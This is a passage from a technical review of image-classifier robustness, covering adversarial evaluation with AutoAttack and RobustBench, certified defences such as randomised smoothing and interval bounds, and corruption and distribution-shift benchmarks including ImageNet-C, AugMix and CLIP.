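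Using a variety of attacks makes a large difference to the measured accuracy. One CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 81.30%. The attack with the cross-entropy loss lowered this only to 79.67%, which would suggest an almost perfect defence, but the four attacks together lowered it to 40.22%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks whose answers involved no randomness. For all but one, the robust accuracy was lower than originally reported, and for 13 it was more than 10 points lower. One network fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%, and another from 31.4% to zero. Adversarially trained networks lost much less accuracy. One from Mądry's team fell from 47.04% to 44.04%, and one trained with TRADES fell from 56.43% to 53.08%.

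RobustBench is a public ranking based on AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues set limits on the image changes allowed for each dataset and tested the submitted networks themselves rather than accept submitters' figures. They publish a lower result beside the original if anyone finds a stronger attack on a listed network. They exclude networks that have zero gradients, use randomness or solve an optimisation problem for each input, because no standard test works reliably on these. The exclusions could keep out a good defence, but a smaller ranking that people could trust was probably worth that risk, given how many defences had failed.

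### What resistance costs on ordinary images

A RobustBench entry lists a network's clean accuracy but not what the same network would have scored with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) added that comparison for 186 robust networks. Two of the ranking's four tracks use CIFAR-10, one uses ImageNet, and one uses CIFAR-100, which has photographs of the same size as CIFAR-10 but 100 labels. The second CIFAR-10 track limits the total change to an image instead of the change to each colour value. The square root of the summed squared changes may not exceed 0.5, with colour values running from 0 to 1. An attacker who spread the change evenly could move each value by only about 2 steps out of 255.

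| Track | Networks | Average clean accuracy lost against the best ordinary network | Average lost against an ordinary network of the same or similar design | Most robust network: clean / robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 points | 7.6 points | 93.6% / 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, total change 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 points | 3.5 points | 95.51% / 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 points | 17.5 points | 75.13% / 44.78% |
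| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 points | 8.5 points | 78.80% / 62.12% |

The best ordinary network on CIFAR-10 has a clean accuracy of 99.5%, which is 5.9 points higher than that of the most robust network. On the 10,000 unaltered test images, the most robust network therefore makes about 640 errors, compared with 50 for the ordinary one.

Comparing networks of similar design is fairer, because the best ordinary networks often use newer designs than the robust ones. But for 94 of the 184 networks that Bunzel could match, no ordinary result existed for the exact design, so the comparison uses a related one. The CIFAR-100 figure of 17.5 points is probably too high as a result. The most robust CIFAR-100 network is supposedly 20.21 points below its ordinary counterpart, which implies that the counterpart scored 95.34%. Bunzel gives the same score for that counterpart on CIFAR-10, and a similar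 ordinary network reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. With exact matches only, the average loss on CIFAR-100 is 14.0 points, though this is based on just ten networks. On the other tracks, exact matches give losses of 7.9, 4.0 and 8.5 points.

The figures may also understate how much adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images, because about a quarter of the robust networks on the main CIFAR-10 track trained on extra images, which would probably have helped an ordinary network too.

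Both robust and clean accuracy have improved despite the trade-off. Between the network from Mądry's team and the best one in the ranking, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to 75%, and clean accuracy from 87% to 93.6%. Raising β lowers a given network's clean accuracy, but larger networks and more training images have improved both measures. The newest network in RobustBench dates from 2024, so the ranking may not include the best network that now exists.

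Adversarial training can worsen calibration as well as clean accuracy. Croce and colleagues found that robust networks were markedly underconfident, which made them worse calibrated than ordinary networks. A hospital that used such a network and sent its low-confidence images to a radiologist would send many that the network had classified correctly.

### How far more computing and more data would go

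After years of work, the best networks still fail on a quarter of the CIFAR-10 images under attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether larger networks and more training images would solve the problem. They trained networks of 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 pictures, which they made with image generators of varying quality. They then fitted a formula to the results, which for pictures of perfect quality is:

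L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training images. The other letters are fitted constants (this α and β are unrelated to the earlier ones). As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving only E. From this they estimated that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, regardless of the amount of computing.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people score about 90% on the altered images, and that a network would need roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations of training to match them. That would take 25,000 high-end graphics processors about 3,000 years. The estimate extrapolates to as much as a billion times the computation used to train their best network, which took more than 10²¹ operations and reached 73.71%. It also assumes the same training method and type of network, so it is better evidence that current methods are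 inefficient than that 90% is unreachable.

The human figure came from the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the team labelled the altered pictures, and then the originals. Average human accuracy on the whole altered test set was 90.46%, assuming that people would get the remaining 7,371 images right. People got about a tenth of the images wrong, apparently because many of these no longer fitted their labels. Some showed nothing recognisable, and others clearly showed something else, such as a picture officially labelled "horse" that people saw as another animal.

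The tenth includes some ordinary mistakes, because the three people also misread some of the unaltered pictures. A stricter count, which also used answers from the vision-language model GPT-4, found 727 invalid images, 7.3% of the test set. Without these, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. Three raters who knew the purpose of the study are a weak basis for an exact figure, but a large number of invalid images would mean that the limit of 8/255 does not serve its intended purpose. Those pictures would then be like the example with the narrow bands, and part of the trade-off would be unavoidable after all.

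More data has a different effect when the training is not adversarial. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 existing networks trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They altered ImageNet pictures with colour shifts, geometric overlays, added objects, noise, blur and changes of artistic style, and measured how often an alteration turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Networks trained on ten times as much data failed 3.2 percentage points less often. But networks with more data also tended to be larger. Once the researchers separated the two effects, ten times the data lowered the failure rate by only 0.46 points, while ten times the weights lowered it by 12.5.

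The choice of images seemed to matter more than their number. The network that failed least often, at 10.3%, had trained on 142 million carefully selected images. Networks trained on about 155 times as many did almost as well. These networks also differ in design and training method, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of selection.

None of this shows that ordinary training on more images protects a network against a determined attacker. Zimmerli and colleagues set no limit on the size of the changes, many of which were obvious, and did not use gradients to search for the worst one. Their results are more comparable to results on ImageNet-C and LAION-C than to results on RobustBench.

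### Does it matter if nobody is attacking?

Critics have long questioned whether resistance to tiny changes is a useful measure, and Croce and colleagues themselves describe it as necessary but not sufficient. A real attacker need not stay within 8/255, and could rotate the picture, change its colours or put a sticker on the object. Some classifiers may also have no attacker, since nobody who sends X-rays to a hospital's classifier, for example, is likely to want it to fail. Thousands of tiny changes will hardly ever combine by chance to cause an error there, but the accuracy that adversarial training loses on unaltered images affects the classifier's work every day.

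Suppose the best ordinary network on CIFAR-10 classifies 99.5% of unaltered images correctly but none under attack, while the most robust network classifies 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.28% of attacked images correctly. The robust network then makes fewer errors overall only if an attacker has altered more than about 7% of the images. Few uses come near that rate. But this calculation counts every error equally, and attackers do not choose their images at random. For a filter that blocks illegal pictures, or a face-recognition lock, a single successful attack may matter more than many ordinary mistakes.

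The main reply to the critics is that an attack reveals what a network relies on, even if nobody would ever carry it out. Mądry and colleagues saw adversarial examples as evidence that networks were not learning the underlying concepts robustly. A network can classify unaltered images accurately by using faint patterns that happen to correlate with a label in the training images but mean nothing to a person. An attacker can reverse these patterns without visibly changing the picture, and a new camera might remove them by accident.

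The invalid images offer some support for the first half of this argument. In 39% of them, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the adversarially trained network. To fool that network, the attack often had to add something that people could see too. Bartoldson and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which pictures made to fool a robust network fooled people more easily than pictures made to fool an ordinary one. Adversarial training seems to move networks away from features that people cannot see and towards features that people use.

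It is less clear that such a network will cope better with a new camera or hospital, because resistance to one kind of change does not always carry over to another. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned a network on pictures overlaid with geometric patterns, and it learned to cope with patterns of new shapes, sizes and angles, but not new colours. A hospital worried about new scanners rather than attackers would learn more from testing the network on images from those scanners than from its robust accuracy.

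## Randomised smoothing: proving that small changes cannot alter an answer

Testing a network against known attacks gives only an upper limit on its robust accuracy. A lower limit requires a proof, called a certificate, that covers every allowed change. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and for which there is a certificate that no change up to a given size can alter the answer.

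Proving anything directly about a large network is hard, so Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, built a new classifier around the network and proved guarantees about that classifier instead. Other researchers had already proposed this method, called randomised smoothing, but with weaker guarantees.

### A vote among noisy copies

Smoothing starts with any classifier f, the base classifier. A program makes many copies of the picture, adds fresh random noise to each, and runs f on every copy. The most common label is the answer of the smoothed classifier g:

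g(x) = the label c with the highest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

Here x is the picture, P means probability and ε is the noise. Each colour value gets its own random change, drawn from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of σ. Colour values run from 0 to 1, so a σ of 0.5 makes the picture very noisy. An attacker's change is small by comparison, so the noisy copies of the altered picture are much like those of the original, and the vote cannot shift far.

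### The certified radius

Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the winning label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that g's answer stays the same for every change smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

R is the certified radius. The size of a change is the square root of the summed squares of the changes to the pixel values, as in RobustBench's second CIFAR-10 track. Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. Since 99% of draws fall below 2.33, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and, by symmetry, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. If σ is 0.5, p_A is at least 0.99, and p_B is at most 0.01, then R is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

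The reason is easiest to see with only two labels, cat and dog, where the formula shortens to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). When the attacker moves the picture, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. Suppose the only known fact about f is that it labels 99% of the original cloud "cat". The most vulnerable f that fits this fact has all its "dog" answers exactly where the cloud is heading, beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the move. That boundary lies 2.33 standard deviations from the original picture, a distance of 1.16. After a move of length r, the share of "cat" votes is

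Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ)

This stays above one half until the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary. Any other f that fits the known fact keeps at least as many "cat" votes. With more than two labels, the same reasoning also limits how many votes the runner-up can gain, which gives the full formula.

The proof assumes nothing about the internal structure of f, so it applies to networks of any size or design. R cannot be made larger without more information about f, because for the most vulnerable f the vote changes just beyond R. The guarantee covers only the vote, so a base classifier that is right on 99% of noisy copies may still have adversarial examples of its own.

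A change of size 1 could move a single colour value across its full range, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. R would have to be at least 1.74 to cover every change within the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8 steps per value, so the certificate in the example does not cover them all.

### Estimating the vote, and declining to answer

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it. In the experiments by Cohen and colleagues, it classified 100 noisy copies of the image to pick the likely winner, then 100,000 new ones to count how often that label came up. Suppose 99,100 of them are classified as "cat". Luck may have raised this share, so the program calculates a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence, which is about 0.990. It then assigns the remaining 0.010 to the runner-up, which is the worst case.

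A certificate can therefore be false, with a probability of at most 0.1% per image. Over 10,000 images, that allows for about ten false certificates.

If the lower limit for p_A is 0.5 or less, the program returns no answer. This would happen with 50,300 "cat" votes out of 100,000, because a majority that small could be due to chance. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 votes are for "cat", the lower limit for p_A is only 0.99993, which caps R at 3.8σ.

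Giving an answer without a certified radius takes far fewer copies. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues got an answer in 0.15 seconds from 100 copies, though the program declined to answer on 12% of images. With 1,000 copies it declined on 4%, and with 10,000 on 1%. An attacker can exploit this by making a change just inside the certified radius, which may leave the vote so close that the program usually declines. That could be enough to disable a system that has to answer.

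### Training the base classifier

The formula holds for any base classifier, but one that wasn't trained on heavy noise will mislabel most of the copies. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained theirs on images with the same amount of noise added. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) introduced an alternative in which a second network removes the noise from each copy before an ordinary pretrained classifier labels it, so the classifier needs no retraining. The proof still applies because the two networks together count as the base classifier f.

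Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model for the cleaning. Diffusion models generate pictures by starting from random noise and removing it in many steps, so their training covers noise of every strength. Carlini and colleagues ran only one step, because running them all produced sharper pictures with invented details that could turn the object into something else. Even one step loses a lot of information when the noise is strong. An ordinary classifier was right on 85.5% of cleaned CIFAR-10 images at a σ of 0.25 and 44.8% at a σ of 1.

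In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the classifier to cope with images that the diffusion model had cleaned badly. They applied adversarial training to the noise, searching for noise that still misled the classifier after the diffusion model had tried to remove it.

Choosing σ remains a compromise between clean accuracy and certifying larger radii. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, measured this on CIFAR-10, using the off-the-shelf method of Carlini's team with 10,000 noisy copies per image. A σ of 0.25 gave a clean accuracy of 86.6% and a certified accuracy of 57.0% at radius 0.5, but could certify nothing at radius 1. A σ of 1 gave a certified accuracy of 19.3% at radius 1, but clean accuracy fell to 48.0%. They therefore trained another network to choose σ for each image.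 An attacker might try to change that choice, so they smoothed this network too, and the final radius is the smaller of the two networks' certified radii.

### Certified accuracy since 2019

In this table, the figure in brackets is the same classifier's clean accuracy. Results at different radii often come from classifiers with different values of σ.

| Work | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | CIFAR-10, radius 1 | ImageNet, radius 0.5 | ImageNet, radius 1 |
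|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 43% (75%) | 22% (66%) | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 65.5% (91.2%) | 35.5% (81.5%) | 71.1% (82.8%) | 54.3% (77.1%) |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 62.8% (75.2%) | 46.6% (75.2%) | 74% (79%) | 64% (79%) |

The 2025 ImageNet figures come from only 100 images, so chance could move them by about nine points either way. When Hedayatnia and colleagues ran the 2022 method with fine-tuning for comparison, it certified 68% and 59%, a difference of six and five images. The improvement at radius 1 on CIFAR-10 is larger and was measured on 500 images. At radius 0.5 the older result is still higher, though it used a larger classifier with more pretraining. Sun and colleagues' method certified 60.6% and 48.0% on ImageNet, using one classifier for both radii.

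For changes of size 0.5, the most robust network in RobustBench withstood AutoAttack on 87.28% of CIFAR-10 images, while the best certified result here is 65.5%. These are different networks, so the 22-point gap does not measure how many more images a stronger attack would make the RobustBench network misclassify.

### Interval bounds and other proofs without sampling

Some certificates involve no chance at all. Interval bound propagation starts with the range that each colour value can take, such as 92 to 108, and calculates a range for every number inside the network, layer by layer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the rule for a layer that multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds constants b. If μ holds the centres of the ranges going in and r their half-widths, the ranges coming out have

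centre = Wμ + b, half-width = |W| r

where |W| is W with the minus signs removed. Many layers then replace negative numbers with zero, and the program simply does this to both ends of each range. As *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) explains, the aim is a lower bound on the correct label's lead over every other label. If all these bounds are above zero, no allowed change can alter the answer.

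The ranges are usually too wide because the method treats each number as independent of the others. Suppose two numbers inside a network both equal the same colour value, which can be anything from 92 to 108, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the calculated range runs from −16 to 16. This error grows over many layers, until the ranges are too wide to prove anything about an ordinary network.

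Certified training deals with this by including the bounds in the loss, so the network learns weights that keep the ranges narrow. Interval bounds overestimate the worst-case loss, which adversarial training can underestimate. Keeping the bounds tight can make a network less capable. Cohen and colleagues found that smoothing beat a related form of certified training at all but the smallest radii, even when both used the same small network. They attribute this to the other method forcing many of the weights to zero.

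Methods without sampling have long struggled with large networks, but Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained one with about 2 billion weights. They designed every layer so that it cannot enlarge a change to its input. The correct label's lead in the scores then gives a certified radius from a single run of the network. The network certified 22.4% of ImageNet images at radius 1, with a clean accuracy of 41.0%. That is far below what smoothing achieves, but accuracy was still rising as Hu and colleagues enlarged the network.

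### What lies outside the certificate

A certificate covers changes up to a certain total size, and some harmless changes are larger. Brightening every colour value in a 224 by 224 pixel image by one step out of 255, which nobody would notice, is a change of total size 1.52. The answer may well stay the same, but a certificate with a radius of 1 does not guarantee it. Rotating the picture or switching to another scanner changes the image far more.

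A certificate also does not show that the answer is right, because a wrong answer can have as large a radius as a right one. A classifier that labels every picture "cat", for example, would have an unlimited radius on all of them. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only correct answers, but that requires knowing the correct labels, and a doctor with a new X-ray does not know the label.

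Certification is also slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture. At that rate, one processor would take about two months to certify the 50,000 validation images, which helps explain the small test samples. Sun and colleagues, with newer hardware and a tenth as many copies, report 14 seconds for ordinary smoothing on a small CIFAR-10 image and 23 seconds for their own method. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) claims nearly a tenfold speed-up from calculating how noise spreads through a simplified version of the network, but that is still much too slow for a driverless car.

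### Random changes instead of the worst one

When nobody is attacking the network, it may be enough to know how often a small random change causes an error. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that the answer stays correct after a random change within a fixed limit. It is stricter than clean accuracy and more lenient than robust accuracy.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured it for 229 networks on seven datasets. The table shows the results for one network design on CIFAR-10. The last two columns show how often the network stayed correct when every colour value changed at random by up to about 8 or 31 steps, counting only images it labelled correctly before the change.

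| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Stayed correct, 8 steps | Stayed correct, 31 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| On evenly distributed random noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| Adversarial | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% |

As expected, small random changes rarely caused an error, even in the ordinary network. Adversarial training also gave the best protection against random changes, although that was not its purpose. Zhang, Wang and colleagues cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods aimed at random changes.

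Their measure makes adversarial training look better than it would be in use. It excludes images that the network mislabelled from the start, which is reasonable because sticking to a wrong answer is not robustness, but those errors still affect anyone who relies on the network. Multiplying the measure by clean accuracy gives the share of all images that a network labels correctly both before and after the change. At 8 steps, this share is about 93% for both the ordinary network and the noise-trained one, and 84% for the adversarially trained one. At 31 steps, the adversarially trained network reaches 80%, well ahead of the other two, but a network trained on Gaussian noise also reaches 80% and keeps a clean accuracy of 93.3%. Training on noise looks like the better choice for a camera with a noisy sensor and no attacker, and in these tests it took about a tenth as long as adversarial training.

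## Pretraining and data augmentation: coping with new kinds of images

Even without tampering, an image can differ from the training data in more ways than random noise. The camera can shake or lose focus, snow can fall in front of it, and saving a picture as a small file removes detail. Two common ways to prepare a network for such differences are data augmentation, which is training on altered copies of the images as well as the originals, and pretraining, which is training on a large general collection before fine-tuning on the task.

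### Fifteen kinds of damage

ImageNet-C is the usual test of how well a network copes with damaged images. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) created it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* by using a program to apply 15 kinds of damage, called corruptions, to the ImageNet validation images. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather, and digital effects such as low contrast and JPEG compression. Most of them imitate problems that occur with real cameras. Gaussian noise appears in low light, motion blur when the camera moves quickly, and frost when ice crystals form on the lens. Each corruption comes in five strengths, so every image has 75 damaged versions.

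Some corruptions make pictures much harder to recognise than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each network with AlexNet, a network from 2012. For one corruption, the score is

corruption error = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

where E₁ to E₅ are the network's error rates at the five strengths and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. If a network's error rates on fog are 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, and AlexNet's are 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the corruption error is 250/350, or 71%. The average over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error.

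ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, had a mean corruption error of 76.7%. On clean images it made 55% as many errors as AlexNet (23.9% against 43.5%). Newer networks had therefore improved much more on clean photographs than on damaged ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured how far each network's accuracy fell between clean and corrupted images, and found almost no progress from AlexNet to the ResNets.

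"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" asks researchers not to train on its 15 corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how a network handles kinds of damage it did not see in training.

### Why practice on one kind of damage may not help with another

Geirhos (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, compared people with networks on twelve kinds of distortion. Networks trained on a distortion beat people on it but did very badly on others, even when both distortions were kinds of noise. Training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, did not help with uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount, nor did training on uniform noise help with salt-and-pepper noise.

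Training on more kinds of distortion did not solve the problem. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), a review that covers the same experiments, reports that networks still could not handle uniform noise after training on a mixture of clean images, salt-and-pepper noise, low contrast, rotation and several other distortions. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on one type of blur did not generalize to other types, and fine-tuning on several types at once could slightly lower performance.

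The usual explanation is that the network memorises the particular damage in its training images. With salt-and-pepper noise, for example, it could learn to ignore pixels that are completely black or white and rely on the undamaged rest. This doesn't help with uniform noise, which damages every pixel. If the trick works on every training image, nothing in the training loss favours a more general solution.

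### How AugMix trains a network

If a network can memorise a fixed set of alterations, one remedy is to vary them so much that it rarely trains on the same one twice. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) does this with simple operations such as rotating a picture, shifting it sideways or reducing its number of colour levels. It leaves out every operation that resembles an ImageNet-C corruption, including changes to contrast and brightness, and uses no noise or blur.

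The program makes three altered copies of each training image. To make each copy, it applies one, two or three randomly chosen operations in a row, picking a random strength for any operation whose strength is adjustable. It then blends the three copies, pixel by pixel, using random weights that add up to 1. For example, if a colour value is 100, 160 and 60 in the three copies and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the blended value is 50 + 48 + 12 = 110.

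Finally, the program blends the result with the original picture, again in a random proportion. If a value is 120 in the original and 110 in the result, and the original gets a weight of 0.4, the final value is 0.4 × 120 + 0.6 × 110, or 114. Blending helps keep the object recognisable, because a long series of operations can damage a picture so badly that its label no longer fits. The choice of operations also matters, because changing a bird's colours can make it look like another species, and the network would then learn from a wrong label.

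The program repeats the whole procedure to get a second altered version. The network then classifies the original and both versions, and the loss is

ℓ(p₀, y) + λ · JS(p₀, p₁, p₂)

Here p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the network gives for the original and the two altered versions, y is the correct label, and λ sets how much the second part counts. The first part is the ordinary loss on the original. The second, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the three sets of probabilities disagree:

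JS = ⅓ (KL(p₀ ‖ M) + KL(p₁ ‖ M) + KL(p₂ ‖ M))

M is the average of the three sets, and KL(p ‖ M) is the sum of p ln(p/M) over all the labels. If there are only two labels, and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on the original and 0.6 on both altered versions, M is 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for the other label, and JS is about 0.054. JS would be zero if all three sets were the same. Like the second part of the TRADES loss, this term rewards consistent answers, but it uses random alterations instead of the worst one.

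AugMix reduced the average error rate of four network designs on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 29.0% to 12.5%, while the error rate on clean images stayed at about 5%. Adversarial training reduced the error rate on corrupted images only to 27.2% and raised it on clean images to 17.3%. AugMix also improved calibration on both kinds of image.

To find out which parts of the method reduced errors, Hendrycks and colleagues trained one of the four designs with different combinations of them. Its error rate on corrupted images was 26.9% with ordinary training and 17.0% with random series of operations alone. Adding the consistency term to the random operations reduced it to 14.7%, adding blending instead reduced it to 13.1%, and adding both reduced it to 11.2%. Most of the gain therefore came from altering the images in varied ways.

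On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered the mean corruption error of a ResNet-50 from 80.6% to 68.4%. Error fell on every type of corruption, although the network had not been trained on any of them. This is good evidence that training on varied alterations can reduce errors on new ones, but the gains were uneven, ranging from 7 points on brightness to 21 on contrast. The overall gain would also be smaller if measured against the ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and Dietterich had tested earlier, which had the same error on uncorrupted images but a mean corruption error of 76.7%. The test was also limited to corruptions that, like the training alterations, were made by programs that alter existing photographs.

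### Effective robustness

Photographs from a new source differ from the training images in natural ways, such as subject, framing and lighting. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions to see whether methods that help with damage added by a program also help with these natural shifts.

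The comparison needs care because a model that is better at recognising objects in general will usually do better on the new photographs too. On ImageNetV2, the new test set made by repeating ImageNet's collection process, accuracy could be predicted almost exactly from ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore define effective robustness as the accuracy on shifted images beyond that prediction:

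ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the ordinary test set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one, and β is the prediction, which comes from a line fitted to models with no special training for robustness.

Taori and colleagues describe two imaginary models. Model A scores 80% on ordinary images and 75% on shifted ones, and model B scores 90% and 76%. The line that Recht and colleagues found for ImageNetV2 can supply the predictions:

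- For A, the prediction is 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6%, so its effective robustness is 75 − 68.6 = 6.4 points.
- For B, the prediction is 1.11 × 90 − 20.2 = 79.7%, so its effective robustness is 76 − 79.7 = −3.7 points.

B is still slightly more accurate on the shifted images, so it is the better choice for them. Effective robustness is more useful for judging training methods, because it shows whether a method improves accuracy on shifted images beyond what better ordinary accuracy would bring.

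A method can also raise a model's effective robustness while lowering its accuracy on shifted images. Taori and colleagues therefore calculate a second number, relative robustness, which is how much a method changes a given model's accuracy on those images. One of their tests uses short stretches of video in which the frames look nearly the same, and scores each model on the frame it handles worst. On one set of videos, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but their relative robustness averaged −8.5 points for ResNet-50 models because they had lost so much accuracy overall.

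Most methods developed on artificial damage gave no effective robustness on the natural shifts, and a model's robustness to artificial damage was at best a weak predictor of its robustness to natural shifts. Only training on larger and more varied image collections helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. On the newly collected photographs of ImageNetV2, where typical models lost more than 11 points of accuracy, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet labels instead of 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and one trained on a billion Instagram pictures had 1.5.

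Measuring effective robustness also requires a linear trend between models' accuracy on familiar images and their accuracy on new ones. Corso and colleagues found such a trend for wildlife photographs and satellite images, but not for microscope images of lymph-node tissue, where models with similar accuracy on images from familiar hospitals varied widely on images from a new one. A laboratory therefore could not use such a model's published score to predict how accurate it would be on the laboratory's own slides.

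### Training on pictures and captions

Networks trained on captioned images brought much larger gains in 2021. The best known is CLIP, which has one network for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers. Training adjusts both networks so that an image's numbers are close to those of its own caption and far from those of other captions. To classify an image, a program feeds every label into the text network and picks the label whose numbers are closest to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification because the network needs no further training on labelled images from the task.

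Hesse and colleagues compared a large CLIP model with a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet. Both have an ordinary accuracy of 76%, but CLIP was about twice as accurate on sketches, silhouettes, outlines and other unusual renderings of objects. Accuracy on these renderings divided by ordinary accuracy was 1.04 for CLIP and 0.50 for the ResNet-50. The ratio can exceed 1 because the test sets contain different pictures, and those of the renderings can be easier in other respects.

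That comparison does not show which difference between the two models was responsible. CLIP trained on 400 million pictures with captions, while the ResNet-50 trained on about 1.2 million with labels. CLIP also has a different design and 17 times as many weights. The leading explanation is the variety of the training pictures, and several findings support it. In tests by Taori and colleagues, variety was the only thing that helped across several natural shifts. Corso and colleagues cite an experiment in which the content of the pretraining collection had a large effect on robustness. Pretraining without captions also helps, as the comparisons below show, so text cannot be the whole explanation.

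The number of pretraining images alone does not explain robustness well. Taori and colleagues tested one network that was trained on 300 million images and had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. Combining datasets does not always help either. Corso and colleagues also cite a study in which a mixture of pretraining datasets did not give the benefits of each one.

Hesse and colleagues found that vision-language models still beat other models trained on similarly large collections, and suggest that something besides the amount of data helps them. These models may rely more on shape and less on texture, which sketches lack. On pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, vision-language models followed the shape 56% of the time, compared with 35% for similar ordinary models. But a preference for shape is not enough to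 explain the advantage, because adversarial training raised the same figure from 29% to 72%, while accuracy on the renderings, relative to ordinary accuracy, rose only from 60% to 63%.

Pretraining may also help because the network has already seen similar images. A collection of hundreds of millions of web pictures contains many sketches and paintings, just as it contains the blurred photographs that led researchers to build LAION-C. Hesse and colleagues accept that this explains part of the gain. A network that has seen thousands of sketches is useful for classifying sketches, but its score on them is little evidence of how it would handle images absent from the web, such as those from a new type of medical scanner.

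### Fine-tuning can undo the gain

Zero-shot classifiers are often less accurate on a task than networks trained for it, which is a reason to fine-tune them on the task's own images. A survey by Corso and colleagues describes experiments in which Andreassen and colleagues tracked pretrained networks during fine-tuning. The networks had effective robustness before and early in fine-tuning, but it disappeared as training continued until the loss stopped improving.

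A likely reason is that fine-tuning lowers the average loss on only one set of images. If some weights help the network recognise sketches, and the fine-tuning images are all photographs, changing those weights does not raise the loss. Ordinary accuracy improves throughout, so someone tracking only that number would see no reason to stop.

Wortsman and colleagues found a simple remedy, which Corso and colleagues also describe. They kept a copy of the network from before fine-tuning and averaged its weights with those of the fine-tuned network:

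w = (1 − α) w_before + α w_after

With α at 0.5, a weight that was 0.20 before fine-tuning and 0.30 afterwards becomes 0.25. The result is a single network, so it takes no longer to run than either original. Averaging can work here because the second network started from the first, and most of its weights have presumably not moved far. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks would normally produce a useless network.

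After standard fine-tuning, the network scored 86.2% on ImageNet and an average of 68.6% on five shifted test sets. The averaged network scored 87.1% and 77.4%. It made 28% fewer errors on the shifted images without losing accuracy on ImageNet, which is unusual among the methods covered so far. The shifted sets were all variants of ImageNet, though, so the gain could differ on medical images or satellite photographs.

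### Three large comparisons

Experiments on a single method usually measure only one or two aspects of reliability, but three research teams have compared many models on many measures.

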